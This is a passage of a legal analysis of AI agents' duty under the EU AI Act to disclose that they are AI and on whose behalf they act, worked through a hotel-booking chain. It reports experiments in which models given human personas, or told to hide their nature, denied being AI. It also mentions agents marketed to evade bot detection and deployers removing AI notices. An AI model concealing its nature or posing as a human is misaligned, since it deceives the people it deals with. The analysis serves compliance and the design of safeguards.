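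For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation showing that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is an AI. They write that most agents do not disclose their nature by default, which goes somewhat further than their evidence, because they did not test how the agents behave and an agent may identify itself in an e-mail even if its documentation does not mention this. Their data also predate the application of Article 50, so the figure is a baseline and does not show that any provider broke the law.

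Seven of the agents had published stable identifiers and network addresses that websites could use to verify them. Six used identifiers resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. The six agents that supported A2A were all business platforms. A hotel that receives a booking request from one of the agents studied often has no reliable technical way to recognise the agent.

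Some companies have commercial reasons to keep their agents hard to identify. Staufer and colleagues report that the makers of Browser Use advertise that it can get past systems that block bots and browse "like a human". They also report that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself as an agent. Websites may block or restrict visitors they recognise as automated, so a provider that discloses may lose access that a less open competitor keeps, but Article 50(1) contains no exception for this.

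### Disclosing always or only on detection

N could design its subagent to disclose in every message that it is an AI, or to do so only once it detects a person. Waiting for detection would avoid pointless notices between machines and reduce the risk that people stop reading a notice they see many times a day.

But detection usually comes too late. A person must have the notice by the first interaction, but an agent that judges by the style of the replies needs to exchange at least one message first. An agent card or a dedicated technical interface can show in advance whether the other side is software, but only for the start of the conversation. In step 4, N's subagent would correctly classify the hotel's side as software, but the classification would be wrong once Marek replied.

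If the subagent mistakes a person for software, somebody deals with an AI without knowing it and N may face a fine, whereas mistaking software for a person only adds an unnecessary line of text. Detection can also fail when both sides rely on it. If each agent waits for evidence about the other before disclosing that it is an AI, and both write fluent English, neither may ever disclose it. GibberLink avoided this because the caller identified itself without waiting for proof.

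N therefore does better to disclose by default on any channel that people ordinarily use, and to omit the notice only where it has a technical reason to expect only software on the other side. It would have such a reason when querying a room database through a fixed data interface, but not when writing to an inbox, even if the last 50 replies came from a machine. Repeating the notice takes little effort, since one short line at the top of an e-mail is enough.

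### Do models admit to being AI?

N could try to implement this with a sentence in the model's instructions, but experiments suggest that would be unreliable, particularly if a customer has given the agent a name and a personality. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models disclose that they are AI when someone asks directly. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models in text: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Hume's EVI, and models from Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. They asked each model 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions and repeated every combination ten times, for 7,000 cases per model. They also asked the questions in six synthetic voices to the two models that process speech, GPT-4o and EVI, for 42,000 voice cases.

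When told to be a helpful assistant, most of the models disclosed that they were AIs in almost every case, though EVI did so much less often. A simple human persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, reduced the rate to below 50% for most of the text models. When forbidden to say that it was an AI, every text model disclosed in fewer than 1.5% of cases. Gausen and colleagues then began the prompt with a sentence telling the model always to disclose when asked, but under the same prohibition the rate remained below 25%.

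The last result matters for paragraph 31 because a provider might rely on an instruction like the added sentence. That sentence failed against a contrary instruction, which a customer of N could easily write. The test used only single questions in English, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so current systems may do better. An automated grader counted evasive answers as failures to disclose, which seems right for Article 50, since an evasive answer does not inform anyone.

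A second experiment used professional personas and less direct questions. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 models with publicly available weights how they had acquired their knowledge, how they reasoned and what their limits were. Each model had 50 four-question conversations under each of six conditions, for 19,200 responses. Another model judged whether each response acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that it came from an AI.

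| Persona in the instructions | Responses that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

The average across the four professional personas was 36.2%. Individual models ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%, and model size explained little of the variation. Diep did not ask the models whether they were AI, so a response about a surgeon's training is not always a refusal to answer honestly. Some models, however, described a medical school and a residency they had never attended. The study covers only one wording of each persona and no closed commercial models.

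Diep also tested changes to the neurosurgeon's instructions in a separate run of 12,800 responses. A general request to prioritise honesty raised disclosure only from 22.7% to 26.2%. Telling the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised it to 66.6%, although the effect varied widely and disclosure fell in at least one model. Even at 66.6%, an agent would fail to disclose in a third of its responses, which would not satisfy paragraph 40.

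Neither experiment involved agents that write to hotels or pass work to one another, and neither tested whether a model includes a notice in its first message without being asked. N can avoid that problem by having ordinary software add a fixed line to every e-mail, whatever the model writes. This is probably the most practical meaning of "architecture level". Gausen and colleagues prefer to build disclosure into the model itself, because a company further down the chain can remove a label from an interface. They propose disclosure in response to direct questions as a minimum, but concede that it does not help people who never think to ask, a group that probably includes Marek.

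A fixed line can't answer Marek's questions, though, so N also needs a model, or an output filter, that handles them correctly. Tests like the one by Gausen and colleagues do not cover every question that matters under the Guidelines. That test distinguishes questions about identity, such as whether the system is human, from questions about its role, which a model may answer in character. "Are you the guest?" is a question about a role, so a model could pass the test and still answer yes, and Marek would go on believing that he was writing to a person.

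## Which company in a chain of agents must inform the person?

Each provider must design its own agent to identify itself to the people it deals with. In step 4 of the hotel booking, Marek answers N's subagent, so N must inform him if it sells the subagent under its own name. If N only built the subagent to order, as a part of P's travel assistant, P is the provider and must inform him instead. Marek cannot tell the two cases apart, because they differ only in contracts and trademarks that he never sees.

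In our reading, Article 50(1) places the duty on providers, but neither the article nor the Guidelines contain a rule for dividing it when several providers contribute to one exchange.

### Three possible answers

Marek reads a question that N's subagent wrote. It reaches him through B's booking agent and concerns a customer of P. The duty to inform him could fall on:

- N alone, because he answers its agent;
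- P alone, because it sells the assembled service under its name;
- every provider whose agent can reach a person, each for its own agent.

None of the commentary discussed here squarely adopts any of these answers, although some of it comes close.

The argument that only N must inform Marek rests on the word "interact". In paragraph 33 of the Guidelines, the European Commission makes each provider responsible for informing the people who interact with its system, and Marek's reply goes to N's system. N also controls what the subagent writes. Nannini and colleagues come closest to this answer when they point out that people who receive e-mails from a user's agent may not know an AI is involved, and count informing them among the tasks of the agent's provider. But a provider must comply with Article 50(1) before its system goes on sale, when nobody knows which agent will deal with Marek. A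 rule that identifies the responsible company only after the exchange gives the others no guidance on what to build.

The argument that P is the only provider on the guest's side of the negotiation starts from Article 3(3), which says that a company is a provider if it has an AI system developed and sells it under its own name. P's assistant, N's subagent and the software that connects them might together be one AI system. According to Nannini and colleagues, an orchestrator with three specialist subagents could be one system or four, depending on whether the subagents are "independently placed on the market or function only as internal components". If N's subagent is only an internal component, P is the only provider on that side.

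This answer fails if N also sells the subagent to others. In paragraph 11, the European Commission treats a company as the provider if it offers an agent to business customers under its own name, even when those customers build the agent into their own processes. The answer would also be inefficient, because if 20 travel companies used N's subagent, each would have to solve a problem that N could solve once.

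The argument that every provider must inform the person rests on paragraph 31, where the European Commission covers all agents capable of interacting with people and does not select one agent per chain. Each provider would then have to disclose its own agent but not anyone else's, at least on the narrow reading of that paragraph. Marek might see two notices about one question, but he would learn from one that the hotel's software is an AI and from the other that the guest's side is too.

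We find this answer the most convincing because under it each company knows what to build before anyone makes contact. For example, if P's assistant can phone a hotel when the negotiation fails, P must build in a spoken notice, even if the assistant has never made such a call. In step 4, the result is almost the same as if N alone had the duty.

| Company | If N alone must inform Marek | If P alone must inform Marek | If every provider answers for its own agent |
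|---|---|---|---|
| P | Informs Ana, but owes Marek nothing | Informs Ana and ensures that the subagent identifies itself to Marek | Informs Ana and builds in a notice for anyone else the assistant can contact |
| N | Builds a notice for Marek into the subagent | Has no duty under Article 50(1), but gives P whatever their contract requires | Builds a notice into the subagent for Marek and anyone else it can contact |
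| B | Owes nothing for a question that its agent only forwards | Answers for its own product, but not for N's question | Builds in a notice that the booking agent is an AI, unless this is obvious to hotel staff |
| Maker of the model | Has no duty in that role | Has no duty in that role | Has no duty in that role |

### How N and B share the task

B can probably rely on the exception for obvious AI in its dealings with Marek, but N probably cannot. N therefore needs its own notice, which B's software has to deliver. Suppose the booking agent extracts the question from the subagent's message, shows it to Marek in a form and drops the line saying an AI wrote it. B is neither the provider nor the deployer of N's subagent, so Article 50(1) does not require B to keep the line. The European Commission's request to keep marks and labels intact does not mention notices either.

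It is unclear whether N would be in breach. Paragraph 33 requires that people be "effectively and consistently informed", which suggests that sending a notice is not enough if it never reaches the person. But N cannot control every hotel's software. A fair test would be whether N could have foreseen the loss and easily avoided it. For example, N could make the subagent begin its question with "The guest's AI agent asks whether", which B's software is less likely to remove than a separate line at the top.

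The answer may change if the booking agent writes a new question. If Marek also replied to the booking agent, he would interact directly with B's system and not with N's. But in step 4 his reply goes to the subagent, so N cannot assume that B's rewriting relieves it of the duty.

### When does assembling agents make a business a provider?

P is clearly the provider of its travel assistant. It is less clear when P also becomes the provider of the subagent, or when a business that only connects other firms' agents becomes a provider. Under Article 3(3), a business is the provider of an AI system if it meets two conditions: it develops the system or has it developed, and it supplies or uses the system under its own name or trademark.

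If P orders a subagent from N to P's specification and sells it as part of P's assistant, P meets both conditions. P has had the system developed, and N is a contractor.

Rebranding is a harder case. Suppose P buys N's finished subagent and sells it as "P Negotiator". P has put its name on the product but has neither developed it nor had it developed. For high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest requirements, Article 25 makes anyone who puts their name or trademark on the system its provider, as Nannini and colleagues explain. A negotiating agent for hotel rooms isn't high-risk, so P could argue that N remains the provider. N could reply that it never offered the product under its own name. If both were right, the subagent would have no provider, which a court is unlikely to accept. We think P is the more likely provider because it presents the product as its own, but the text leaves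 room for doubt.

A company that builds an agent for its own use is also a provider. If hotel H's technicians connected a model, a calendar and an e-mail account to make their own booking agent, H would be its provider as well as its deployer.

Many businesses do something in between by configuring an agent on another company's platform. Choosing from the platform's settings looks like ordinary use, whereas combining a model with the business's own instructions, data and tools looks more like development. Nannini and colleagues describe an agent assembled from one company's model, another's orchestration software and a third's configuration. They conclude that, before the agent reaches its users, each company may have to check whether it has become a provider. But they rely on Article 25's conditions for becoming a provider, which don't apply to most agents that only need a notice.

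A company can also become a provider by modifying another firm's system, but paragraph 11 sets no threshold, and its only example is new training data. Two tests elsewhere in EU law do not fit. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" partly by comparison with the provider's initial conformity assessment, which high-risk systems undergo but N's subagent does not. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat a company as a new provider if it adapts a model using more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold applies to models rather than systems, and Nannini and colleagues report criticism that it covers both too much and too little.

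A change that lets an agent contact people should also count as a modification, although the Commission has not said so. Such a change matters more for a notice than retraining does. Suppose N sells a subagent that can only query room databases, and P connects it to a phone line. The subagent can now talk to people, so Article 50(1) applies to it for the first time. If only retraining counted as modification, N would be responsible for phone calls that it never designed the subagent to make.

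By contrast, integrating a system does not by itself transfer the duty. In paragraph 11, the European Commission describes customers who integrate a system into their processes "without the need for modifications or additional components". The company that supplied the system remains the provider. Hotel H is such a customer if it connects B's booking agent to its reservations desk and changes nothing else.

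P adds its own assistant and the software that passes tasks to N's subagent. Adding these components makes P the provider of the larger product, but N can remain responsible for the subagent, just as the first provider of a modified system remains responsible for the original. P and N can therefore both be providers in the same booking.

### Makers of models and open-source components

The company that trained the language model inside N's subagent has no duty to Marek, because Article 50 applies to AI systems, not models. In paragraph 27, the European Commission still encourages makers of models to help agents identify themselves, since this makes compliance easier for companies such as N. If the same company makes the model and the agent, it may build the necessary measures into the model, but it must give the notice because it is the agent's provider.

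The most advanced models are a partial exception. Article 55(1)(b) requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm, to mitigate that risk. The Commission says measures for identifying AI interactions may, where appropriate, form part of the mitigation. This gives the Commission a reason to ask whether such a model supports disclosure, but it does not create a duty to inform Marek.

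Open-source components are in a similar position. Paragraph 24 exempts providers of free and open-source software, data, models, tools, services and processes that others customise and integrate, unless the component is itself an AI system "in part or in whole". A library that passes messages between agents would normally be exempt, but a downloadable package containing a working negotiating agent probably would not, even if most of it were ordinary software. The package's publisher would be a provider and would have to build in a notice despite the open-source licence.

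There are good reasons to encourage work on the model as well as on the agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that a model's maker can address some risks, such as prohibited content and the disclosure of sensitive training data, more effectively than agent developers can separately. The argument also applies to direct questions such as "Are you an AI?", because a model that answers them honestly improves every agent built on it. It applies less well to the first notice, because the model lacks information about whether its text will go into a database or to a receptionist. N's software is more likely to have that information.

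### When a deployer removes the notice

In the booking, P is both the provider of the assistant and the deployer of N's subagent, as paragraph 15 allows. It deploys the subagent because it decides to use it and chooses the purpose. As the provider, P must ensure that the assistant identifies itself to Ana, but Article 50(1) gives P no duty as the deployer.

Now suppose P instructs the subagent to sign its e-mails as "Sofia from reservations" and never to mention AI. P's instruction keeps Marek from learning that he is dealing with an AI, but N has the duty to inform him. In its summary of the draft Guidelines, Covington (2026) calls providers' duties "upstream" and deployers' duties "downstream-facing". The notice is unusual because the duty is upstream but a downstream company can prevent the person from seeing it.

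Gardhouse and colleagues warn against separating responsibility from practical control, which is a reason to place duties upstream. They cite the United States, where software companies have sometimes passed the management of risks on to end users. Article 50(1) avoids this separation when N controls the notice. If P can remove the notice, the problem is reversed, because N has the duty but P has practical control.

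N's responsibility depends largely on how P removed the notice. If N included a setting that turns the notice off, N sold a system that can deal with people without informing them. The European Commission requires the notice to work whoever deploys the system, so N can hardly blame P for using the setting.

N would also be in a weak position if it relied on an instruction to the model that P's contrary instruction then overrode. Experiments by Gausen and colleagues showed how easily this happens. Discussing cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, Nannini and colleagues argue that telling a model not to delete files is no real safeguard, and that the software around the model should prevent it from deleting them. The same reasoning applies to a notice that a deployer has an incentive to suppress.

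The hardest case is when N's software adds a fixed notice to every e-mail and P uses a filter to delete it from outgoing e-mails. N has followed the Commission's advice to build disclosure into the architecture. It can also point to paragraphs 11 and 33, which refer to the system "as placed on the market or put into service by that provider", because the system it supplied included the notice and P removed it from the output.

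An authority might then treat P as the provider of a new system made up of the subagent and the filter, particularly if the e-mails went out under P's name. This would be sensible, but it stretches the definition if P added only the filter. This approach wouldn't work against a deployer that gets the unmodified subagent to omit the notice.

Ana could cause the same problem by telling P's assistant to pose as her when it writes to the hotel. She is not a deployer, because her use is personal, so only P could prevent it.

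N's terms of service can and should prohibit deployers from removing the notice, but the prohibition may not protect N if the product makes removal easy. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar rule in the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems, under which a disclaimer excluding high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Those guidelines concern a different part of the Act, but an authority could apply the same reasoning to notices.

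Other laws fill only part of the gap. EU consumer law prohibits traders from misleading consumers about the main characteristics of a service, and the European Commission notes in paragraph 50 that AI functionality may be such a characteristic. This protects Ana, whom P, as a provider, must already inform, but not Marek, because he is answering as a hotel employee and not as a consumer.

Data protection law does apply to deployers. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority confirmed in February 2026 that an organisation that deploys an agent and determines the purposes and essential means of its data processing remains responsible for that processing. P may therefore have to tell Marek how it uses his personal data. But the Commission points out in paragraph 52 that this information serves a different purpose from a notice. P might be able to provide it without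 telling Marek that Sofia is an AI.

### Why Article 25 does not help

P, N and B each need information from the others. P needs to know whether the subagent contacts people and whether anyone can turn off its notice. N needs to know how B's software will display the subagent's messages. For high-risk systems, Article 25 requires a provider and its suppliers of components and tools to agree in writing on the information, capabilities and technical access that the provider needs to comply.

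Article 25 also applies when a company changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. The company becomes the new provider, and the first provider must cooperate with it. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Digital Omnibus made this duty more specific. The first provider must:

- supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the high-risk requirements;
- disclose the system's known limitations and the ways in which it can fail;
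- give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The first provider is exempt if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use.

None of this covers the hotel booking, because negotiating a room rate is not a high-risk use. If P and N built an agent that screens job applicants, Article 25 would eventually apply. Syed and colleagues give the new starting dates for the relevant sections of the Act as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 50 has applied since August 2026, so companies needed working notices before the Act gave them any right to this information, and most companies will never get that right.

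Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to supply technical documentation to companies like N, whether or not the agent built on the model is high-risk. But Gardhouse and colleagues consider the required disclosures too general to support close oversight of agents. N may learn what the model can do but not how often it claims to be human when given a name and a job, and would have to test that itself.

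Everything else depends on contracts. A useful agreement between P and N would:

- state who is the provider of the subagent;
- list the channels through which it can contact people;
- describe its notice, and prohibit P from removing it;
- require N to tell P about model updates that change how the subagent answers questions about its nature.

A large travel company may get such terms, but a small one that subscribes to N's service online will probably have to accept N's standard terms.

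N and B may have no contract, because their agents can first interact when the subagent writes to the hotel. Extending Article 25 to all agents would not solve this. Nannini and colleagues criticise the requirement of written agreements because it assumes companies already know each other, whereas an agent may choose a tool or service while it is working. They add that a recital only encourages tool suppliers to cooperate. For companies that don't know each other, such as N and B, a common technical format for notices would probably achieve more than a duty to sign contracts.

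### Criticism of the Act's roles

Gardhouse and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a "many-hands problem". Responsibility, control and knowledge are spread over so many companies that none sees the whole risk. The Act assigns duties to model makers, system providers and deployers, and assumes that each company learns enough from those before it in the chain. According to the paper, this assumption is less realistic when agents of different companies deal with each other. Companies that supply the tools agents use may fit none of these three roles.

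The paper proposes that the EU's AI Office, or another central body, should pool the information that authorities already collect under the Act. This could reveal patterns that no single company can see, but it would do little for Marek, because the reports and registrations it describes mostly concern high-risk systems and general-purpose models. N does not have to register its subagent or report how it identifies itself. The paper also concentrates on high-risk agents built on models with systemic risk, which Article 25 at least covers. Its criticism of fragmented responsibility therefore applies more strongly to agents that need only a notice, though its proposal would help less with them.

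Nannini and colleagues extend transparency to everyone whose "rights or interests are touched by the agent's actions", including people who see an agent's post and people whose accounts an agent changes. This goes further than any of the three answers above and than Article 50(1), which covers only people who interact with the AI system.

The inventory of affected people that Nannini and colleagues recommend could still help assemblers. They find that ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard for assessing the impact of AI systems, has no method for adding the people affected by each subagent to the orchestrator's assessment. P could follow the standard carefully, list Ana and never consider Marek.

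Both papers refer to *Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet for The Future Society, a think tank. Gardhouse and colleagues, who include Oueslati, build on its analysis of how the Act applies to agents. Nannini and colleagues quote its conclusion that the technical standards then under development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Those standards concern the requirements for high-risk systems, so improving them would not settle who must inform Marek.

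Other work suggests that the Act does not need separate roles for agents. Syed and colleagues argue that a system's treatment depends on its provider and deployer, purpose and functions, field of use and risk class, not on whether its architecture is agentic. Nannini and colleagues agree that the legislature deliberately chose to regulate systems rather than architectures. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants a legal definition of "orchestrator", because P, N and B all fit the existing definition of a provider. It answers the many-hands problem less convincingly, because that problem concerns what the companies know and control.

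In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues complained that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Guidelines have since provided some, but they do not address rebranded agents or deployers who remove a notice.

The legislature could address much of this problem with a smaller change than creating new roles. If it extended Article 25's rules on rebranding and substantial modification to systems covered by Article 50(1), P would become the provider when it sold N's subagent as its own. If it also treated removing a notice as a substantial modification, P would be responsible in Sofia's case. The Commission could recommend the same approach in a future version of the Guidelines, but it cannot impose a duty on deployers that Article 50(1) does not contain.

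## Must an agent say on whose behalf it acts?

Article 50(1) does not require an agent to name the person it acts for. In paragraph 31 of the Guidelines, however, the European Commission says that agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are ...". An authority probably could not fine a provider solely because its agent failed to name that person. But the Commission has identified a real problem, because a hotel receptionist who learns only that a machine wrote a booking e-mail still does not know who will pay for the room.

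### Why the text does not support the wider duty

Article 50(1) mentions only that people must be told they are interacting with an AI system. The Guidelines are inconsistent on whether an agent must also disclose on whose behalf it acts. Paragraph 35, which sets out the substance of the notice, covers only the counterpart's "artificial, non-human nature". The May draft did not mention the principal, and Conventus Law thought that even the draft went further than the Act, which never uses the word "agent". Paul, Weiss list the double disclosure in their account of the final Guidelines but do not discuss its legal basis.

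The wider duty also fits badly with a rule addressed to providers. N's subagent is always an AI, so N can build a statement of that fact into every e-mail. But the principal changes with each task, and N depends on P to supply the name. N can add a field for the name and block any e-mail that leaves it empty, but it cannot check whether P has filled it in truthfully. Article 50(1) places no duty on P as the subagent's deployer.

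### What the principal's name adds

The Commission's brief explanation is that people need to know where a message comes from, who has delegated authority to the agent, and who is accountable for what it does.

Telling people that an agent is an AI may not be enough to protect them from impersonation. Suppose an agent writes to Ana that it is hotel H's AI assistant and needs her card number again. If a fraudster runs the agent, its statement that it is an AI is true but does not protect her. A duty to name the real principal would help only indirectly, because fraudsters would ignore it. If honest agents routinely name their principal in a form that others can check, Ana has more reason to distrust an agent that doesn't.

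The accountability argument applies to honest agents too. If Marek holds a room until midnight because N's subagent asked him to, and nobody arrives, the hotel will want to charge someone, and it cannot charge the subagent. Marek learns from the notice that his counterpart has no legal personality, which makes it more important to know on whose behalf it acts.

### Privacy and undisclosed principals

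Ana may have good reasons to stay anonymous while her agent is only asking about prices. A hotel that knows who she is could look up what she paid last time and base its quote on that. Similarly, a company looking for premises may not want landlords to know how large it is.

Human agents may often keep their principals secret. Under the common law, which applies in Ireland, an agent can make a contract without revealing that there is a principal, and the principal can usually enforce it. German law is stricter about representation. Under section 164 of the Civil Code, agents who do not make clear that they act for someone else generally become parties to the contract themselves. But commission agents may still trade in their own name for someone else's account. It seems odd to require software to disclose more than a human broker must.

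The comparison is weaker than it looks. Both legal systems can allow a hidden principal because the other party can still hold the agent, a human or company, to the contract. An AI agent cannot be held to a contract, so if it names nobody, the hotel has no identifiable counterparty. The comparison therefore supports naming one person or company that will answer for the contract, but not everyone who benefits from it. P could take that role and leave Ana unnamed, as a human travel agent could.

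### How far can authorities enforce it?

A market surveillance authority can act against N if N's subagent fails to identify itself as an AI. If the subagent identifies itself as an AI but names no principal, the authority would have to rely on paragraph 31 of the Guidelines, which cannot create a duty that the Act does not contain. N could cite the wording of Article 50(1) and paragraph 35 of the Guidelines in its defence.

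The principal's identity matters more in law when the agent misstates it. If P's assistant told Ana that it was acting for the hotel when it was acting for a reseller, P could be misleading a consumer about a trader's identity, which EU consumer law already prohibits. A notice such as "Sofia's AI assistant at the Grand Hotel" would still disclose the AI, but if the hotel didn't send the message, somebody who believes it did may trust the message for the wrong reason.

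A provider whose agent doesn't say on whose behalf it acts should still expect questions from authorities. A sensible provider will include a field that names the principal anyway, since adding it takes little work and business customers may ask for it.

### Does N's subagent name N, P or Ana?

Paragraph 31 refers to one person "on whose behalf" the agent acts but does not explain how to identify that person in a chain of agents. When the subagent writes to Marek, there are three candidates.

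N is the least convincing candidate for the party the agent acts for, although its name may appear in the e-mail address. N supplies the tool and has no stake in whether anyone gets the room. Naming N would help if the tool malfunctioned, but not if a bill went unpaid.

Whether the subagent acts for P or for Ana depends on who will contract with the hotel. If P buys rooms in its own name and resells them, the subagent acts for P, and Ana is P's customer. If P only arranges a contract between Ana and the hotel, the subagent ultimately acts for Ana, through P. The Commission's emphasis on accountability supports this test, because the contracting party has to pay.

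Even in the second case, the subagent need not give Ana's name in its first message. It can write "I am an AI agent writing for P on behalf of a customer", so that Marek knows what he is dealing with and whom he can contact. The subagent can give her name later, when the hotel needs it to make the booking. This also fits the rule in EU data protection law that companies should process no more personal data than their purpose requires. The Commission has not endorsed disclosure in two stages, but paragraph 31 does not rule it out.

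The other agents are easier cases. B's booking agent acts for hotel H, and P's assistant acts for Ana, who already knows that. She may not know, though, whether anyone else pays the assistant to favour certain hotels. Paragraph 31 does not cover such payments, but some of the rules below do.

### What consumer and e-commerce law already require

Existing law requires traders to identify themselves to consumers, and in some situations to identify the trader they act for. The contact details they must give under the Consumer Rights Directive and the E-Commerce Directive include a postal address, a telephone number and an e-mail address, according to a note on AI chatbots from the legal information service Lexis+. Article 6 of the Consumer Rights Directive also requires a trader who acts for another trader to give the consumer the other trader's identity and address before concluding a distance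 contract. If P sells the room on the hotel's behalf, it must therefore tell Ana which business runs the hotel.

Traders owe these duties to consumers, so Ana does not have to identify herself to the hotel, and the duties do not benefit Marek, who answers as an employee. Article 6 of the E-Commerce Directive goes further by requiring that anyone who receives a commercial communication be able to identify the person on whose behalf it was made. If the subagent wrote to hotels to advertise P's booking service, it would have to make clear that the message came from P. This rule does not cover a question about late check-in, because the question promotes nothing.

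*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) describes EU consumer law as "human-centric" because it assumes that a human reads the information and clicks the button. Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive, for example, requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges them to pay. Busch considers it unclear whether an agent can do this for them. When agents deal with each other through technical interfaces, there is no button to click. Busch suggests functional equivalents, such as an interface through which an agent can withdraw from a contract, and would eventually build consumer protection into the protocols that agents use. Such a protocol could include a field that identifies the agent's principal, though Busch does not propose one.

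Busch wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series. His concern about agents with conflicts of interest does not obviously favour those companies. An agent whose provider also sells its own products or those of paying partners may steer purchases towards them, and a consumer will find this harder to detect than a biased search ranking.

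### Contracts that agents make

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted in 2024, deals directly with the question of who stands behind an agent's actions. It is a template that countries can enact, and it binds nobody by itself. Under Article 5, a contract does not become invalid merely because no human reviewed what the system did. Article 7 then links each action to a person:

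1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected result is not by itself a reason to deny the link.

In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL explains that the second rule attributes an action to the person with the strongest connection to it. Relevant factors include who deploys the system, who controls its settings and who benefits. For N's subagent, the first two point to P and the third partly to Ana. Merely offering the subagent as a service would not normally make N that person. In the guide, UNCITRAL also leaves agency law unchanged and accepts that the person using a system may be acting for somebody else. The subagent's acceptance of a room rate could therefore count as P's act, and national law would determine whether that act bound Ana.

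An optional provision, Article 8, covers unexpected actions. Suppose the subagent accepted ten times the normal rate. The hotel could not rely on the acceptance if P could not reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or should have known, that P did not expect it. This is harder to apply when the hotel also acts through software, because somebody must decide what the hotel "knew". UNCITRAL considered a separate rule on state of mind and left the matter to judges.

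UNCITRAL also considered a duty to disclose information and decided against it. Examples discussed during the drafting included the identity of the party deploying the system and a notice to people who interact with it, both of which appear in paragraph 31. Article 9 only preserves disclosure duties in other laws. The drafters wanted to avoid having one contract law for humans and another for machines. Their solution is coherent, but under it a hotel could have a valid claim against P under Article 7 without any right under the Model Law to learn P's name.

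The European Law Institute, a private association of lawyers and academics, has published model rules for consumers' agents, which it calls digital assistants. Its members adopted them on 15 April 2025, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). They are a proposal for legislators, not law. Article 12, as Busch reports, requires providers to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Ana would learn that P earns more from some hotels than from others, which is probably more useful to her than a statement that the assistant acts for her. (Busch was one of the project's leaders.)

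The European Law Institute's summary page for its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* lists subjects including design requirements, the supply of assistants, the contracts they make and suppliers' liability to third parties, but does not mention a duty to name the consumer to the trader. Draft wording from the same project, in the presentation *Algorithmic Contracts and Consumer Law* (2023), would have given consumers a right to use digital assistants and stopped traders from designing websites to keep the assistants out. This would make disclosure less risky for consumers, since a hotel could not lawfully respond to an agent's disclosure by shutting it out.

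The European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on standard contract terms, in a project that runs until March 2027, according to its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. Standard terms would suit a clause on naming the principal, because P, N and the hotels could adopt it without waiting for legislation.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes it as a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add nearly 20 new obligations. Parliament and Council have not yet taken positions. Busch had urged the Commission to address agents in the proposal, which it does in Article 26.

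Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would apply to traders that offer consumers software capable of concluding contracts. The consumer would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only some of them, or none, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) mentions a maximum price and time limits as possible criteria for deciding which contracts need confirmation. The consumer could change this choice at any time.

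If P were paid to propose a hotel or had another conflict of interest, its assistant would have to tell the consumer and get her confirmation, even if she had chosen to confirm nothing. The proposal thus regulates whose interests an agent serves, but neither law firm describes a duty to tell the hotel who the consumer is. Article 27 even relaxes information duties when both sides of a transaction are automated, as they are in most of step 3.

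William Fry compares the proposal with a US appeals court ruling on Perplexity's agent Comet. The court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity. Based on the evidence so far, the court treated users who instruct Comet as the ones accessing Amazon's systems under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. On that approach, a visit by Ana's agent to the hotel's website would be her visit. But the ruling concerns access to computers and does not decide whether the agent must reveal who she is.

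### Reporting back to Ana

The second disclosure in paragraph 31 goes back to the person who gave the instructions, "at key steps" and at every new interaction. It also covers reliance on other AI systems' outputs, so this is the only place in the Commission's guidance on notices where an exchange between agents itself triggers a disclosure.

The wording does not specify how often P's assistant must interrupt Ana. If the subagent sends it 40 messages during the negotiation, 40 notices would be absurd. The reference to outputs from other AI systems is best read as part of the "key steps", so that the assistant gives notice when Ana has to approve something or receives a report based on those outputs.

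It is also unclear what the disclosure should contain. Ana already knows that the assistant is an AI, so she would learn little from a reminder unless it also identified which parts of the result came from other systems. Paragraph 28 lists preventing overreliance on AI outputs as one purpose of the notice, which supports including this information, although the text does not require it.

For Ana, a useful disclosure could appear at three points:

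- When she opens the assistant, it identifies itself as P's AI agent.
- Before she approves the payment, it adds: "I agreed the price and cancellation terms with the hotel's AI agent. A member of staff answered my question about late arrival."
- In the final summary, it repeats who agreed to what and marks anything that nobody at the hotel has confirmed.

The second message lets her distinguish Marek's answer from the booking agent's. P can provide it only if N's subagent passes on where each answer came from, so P should require this in its contract with N.

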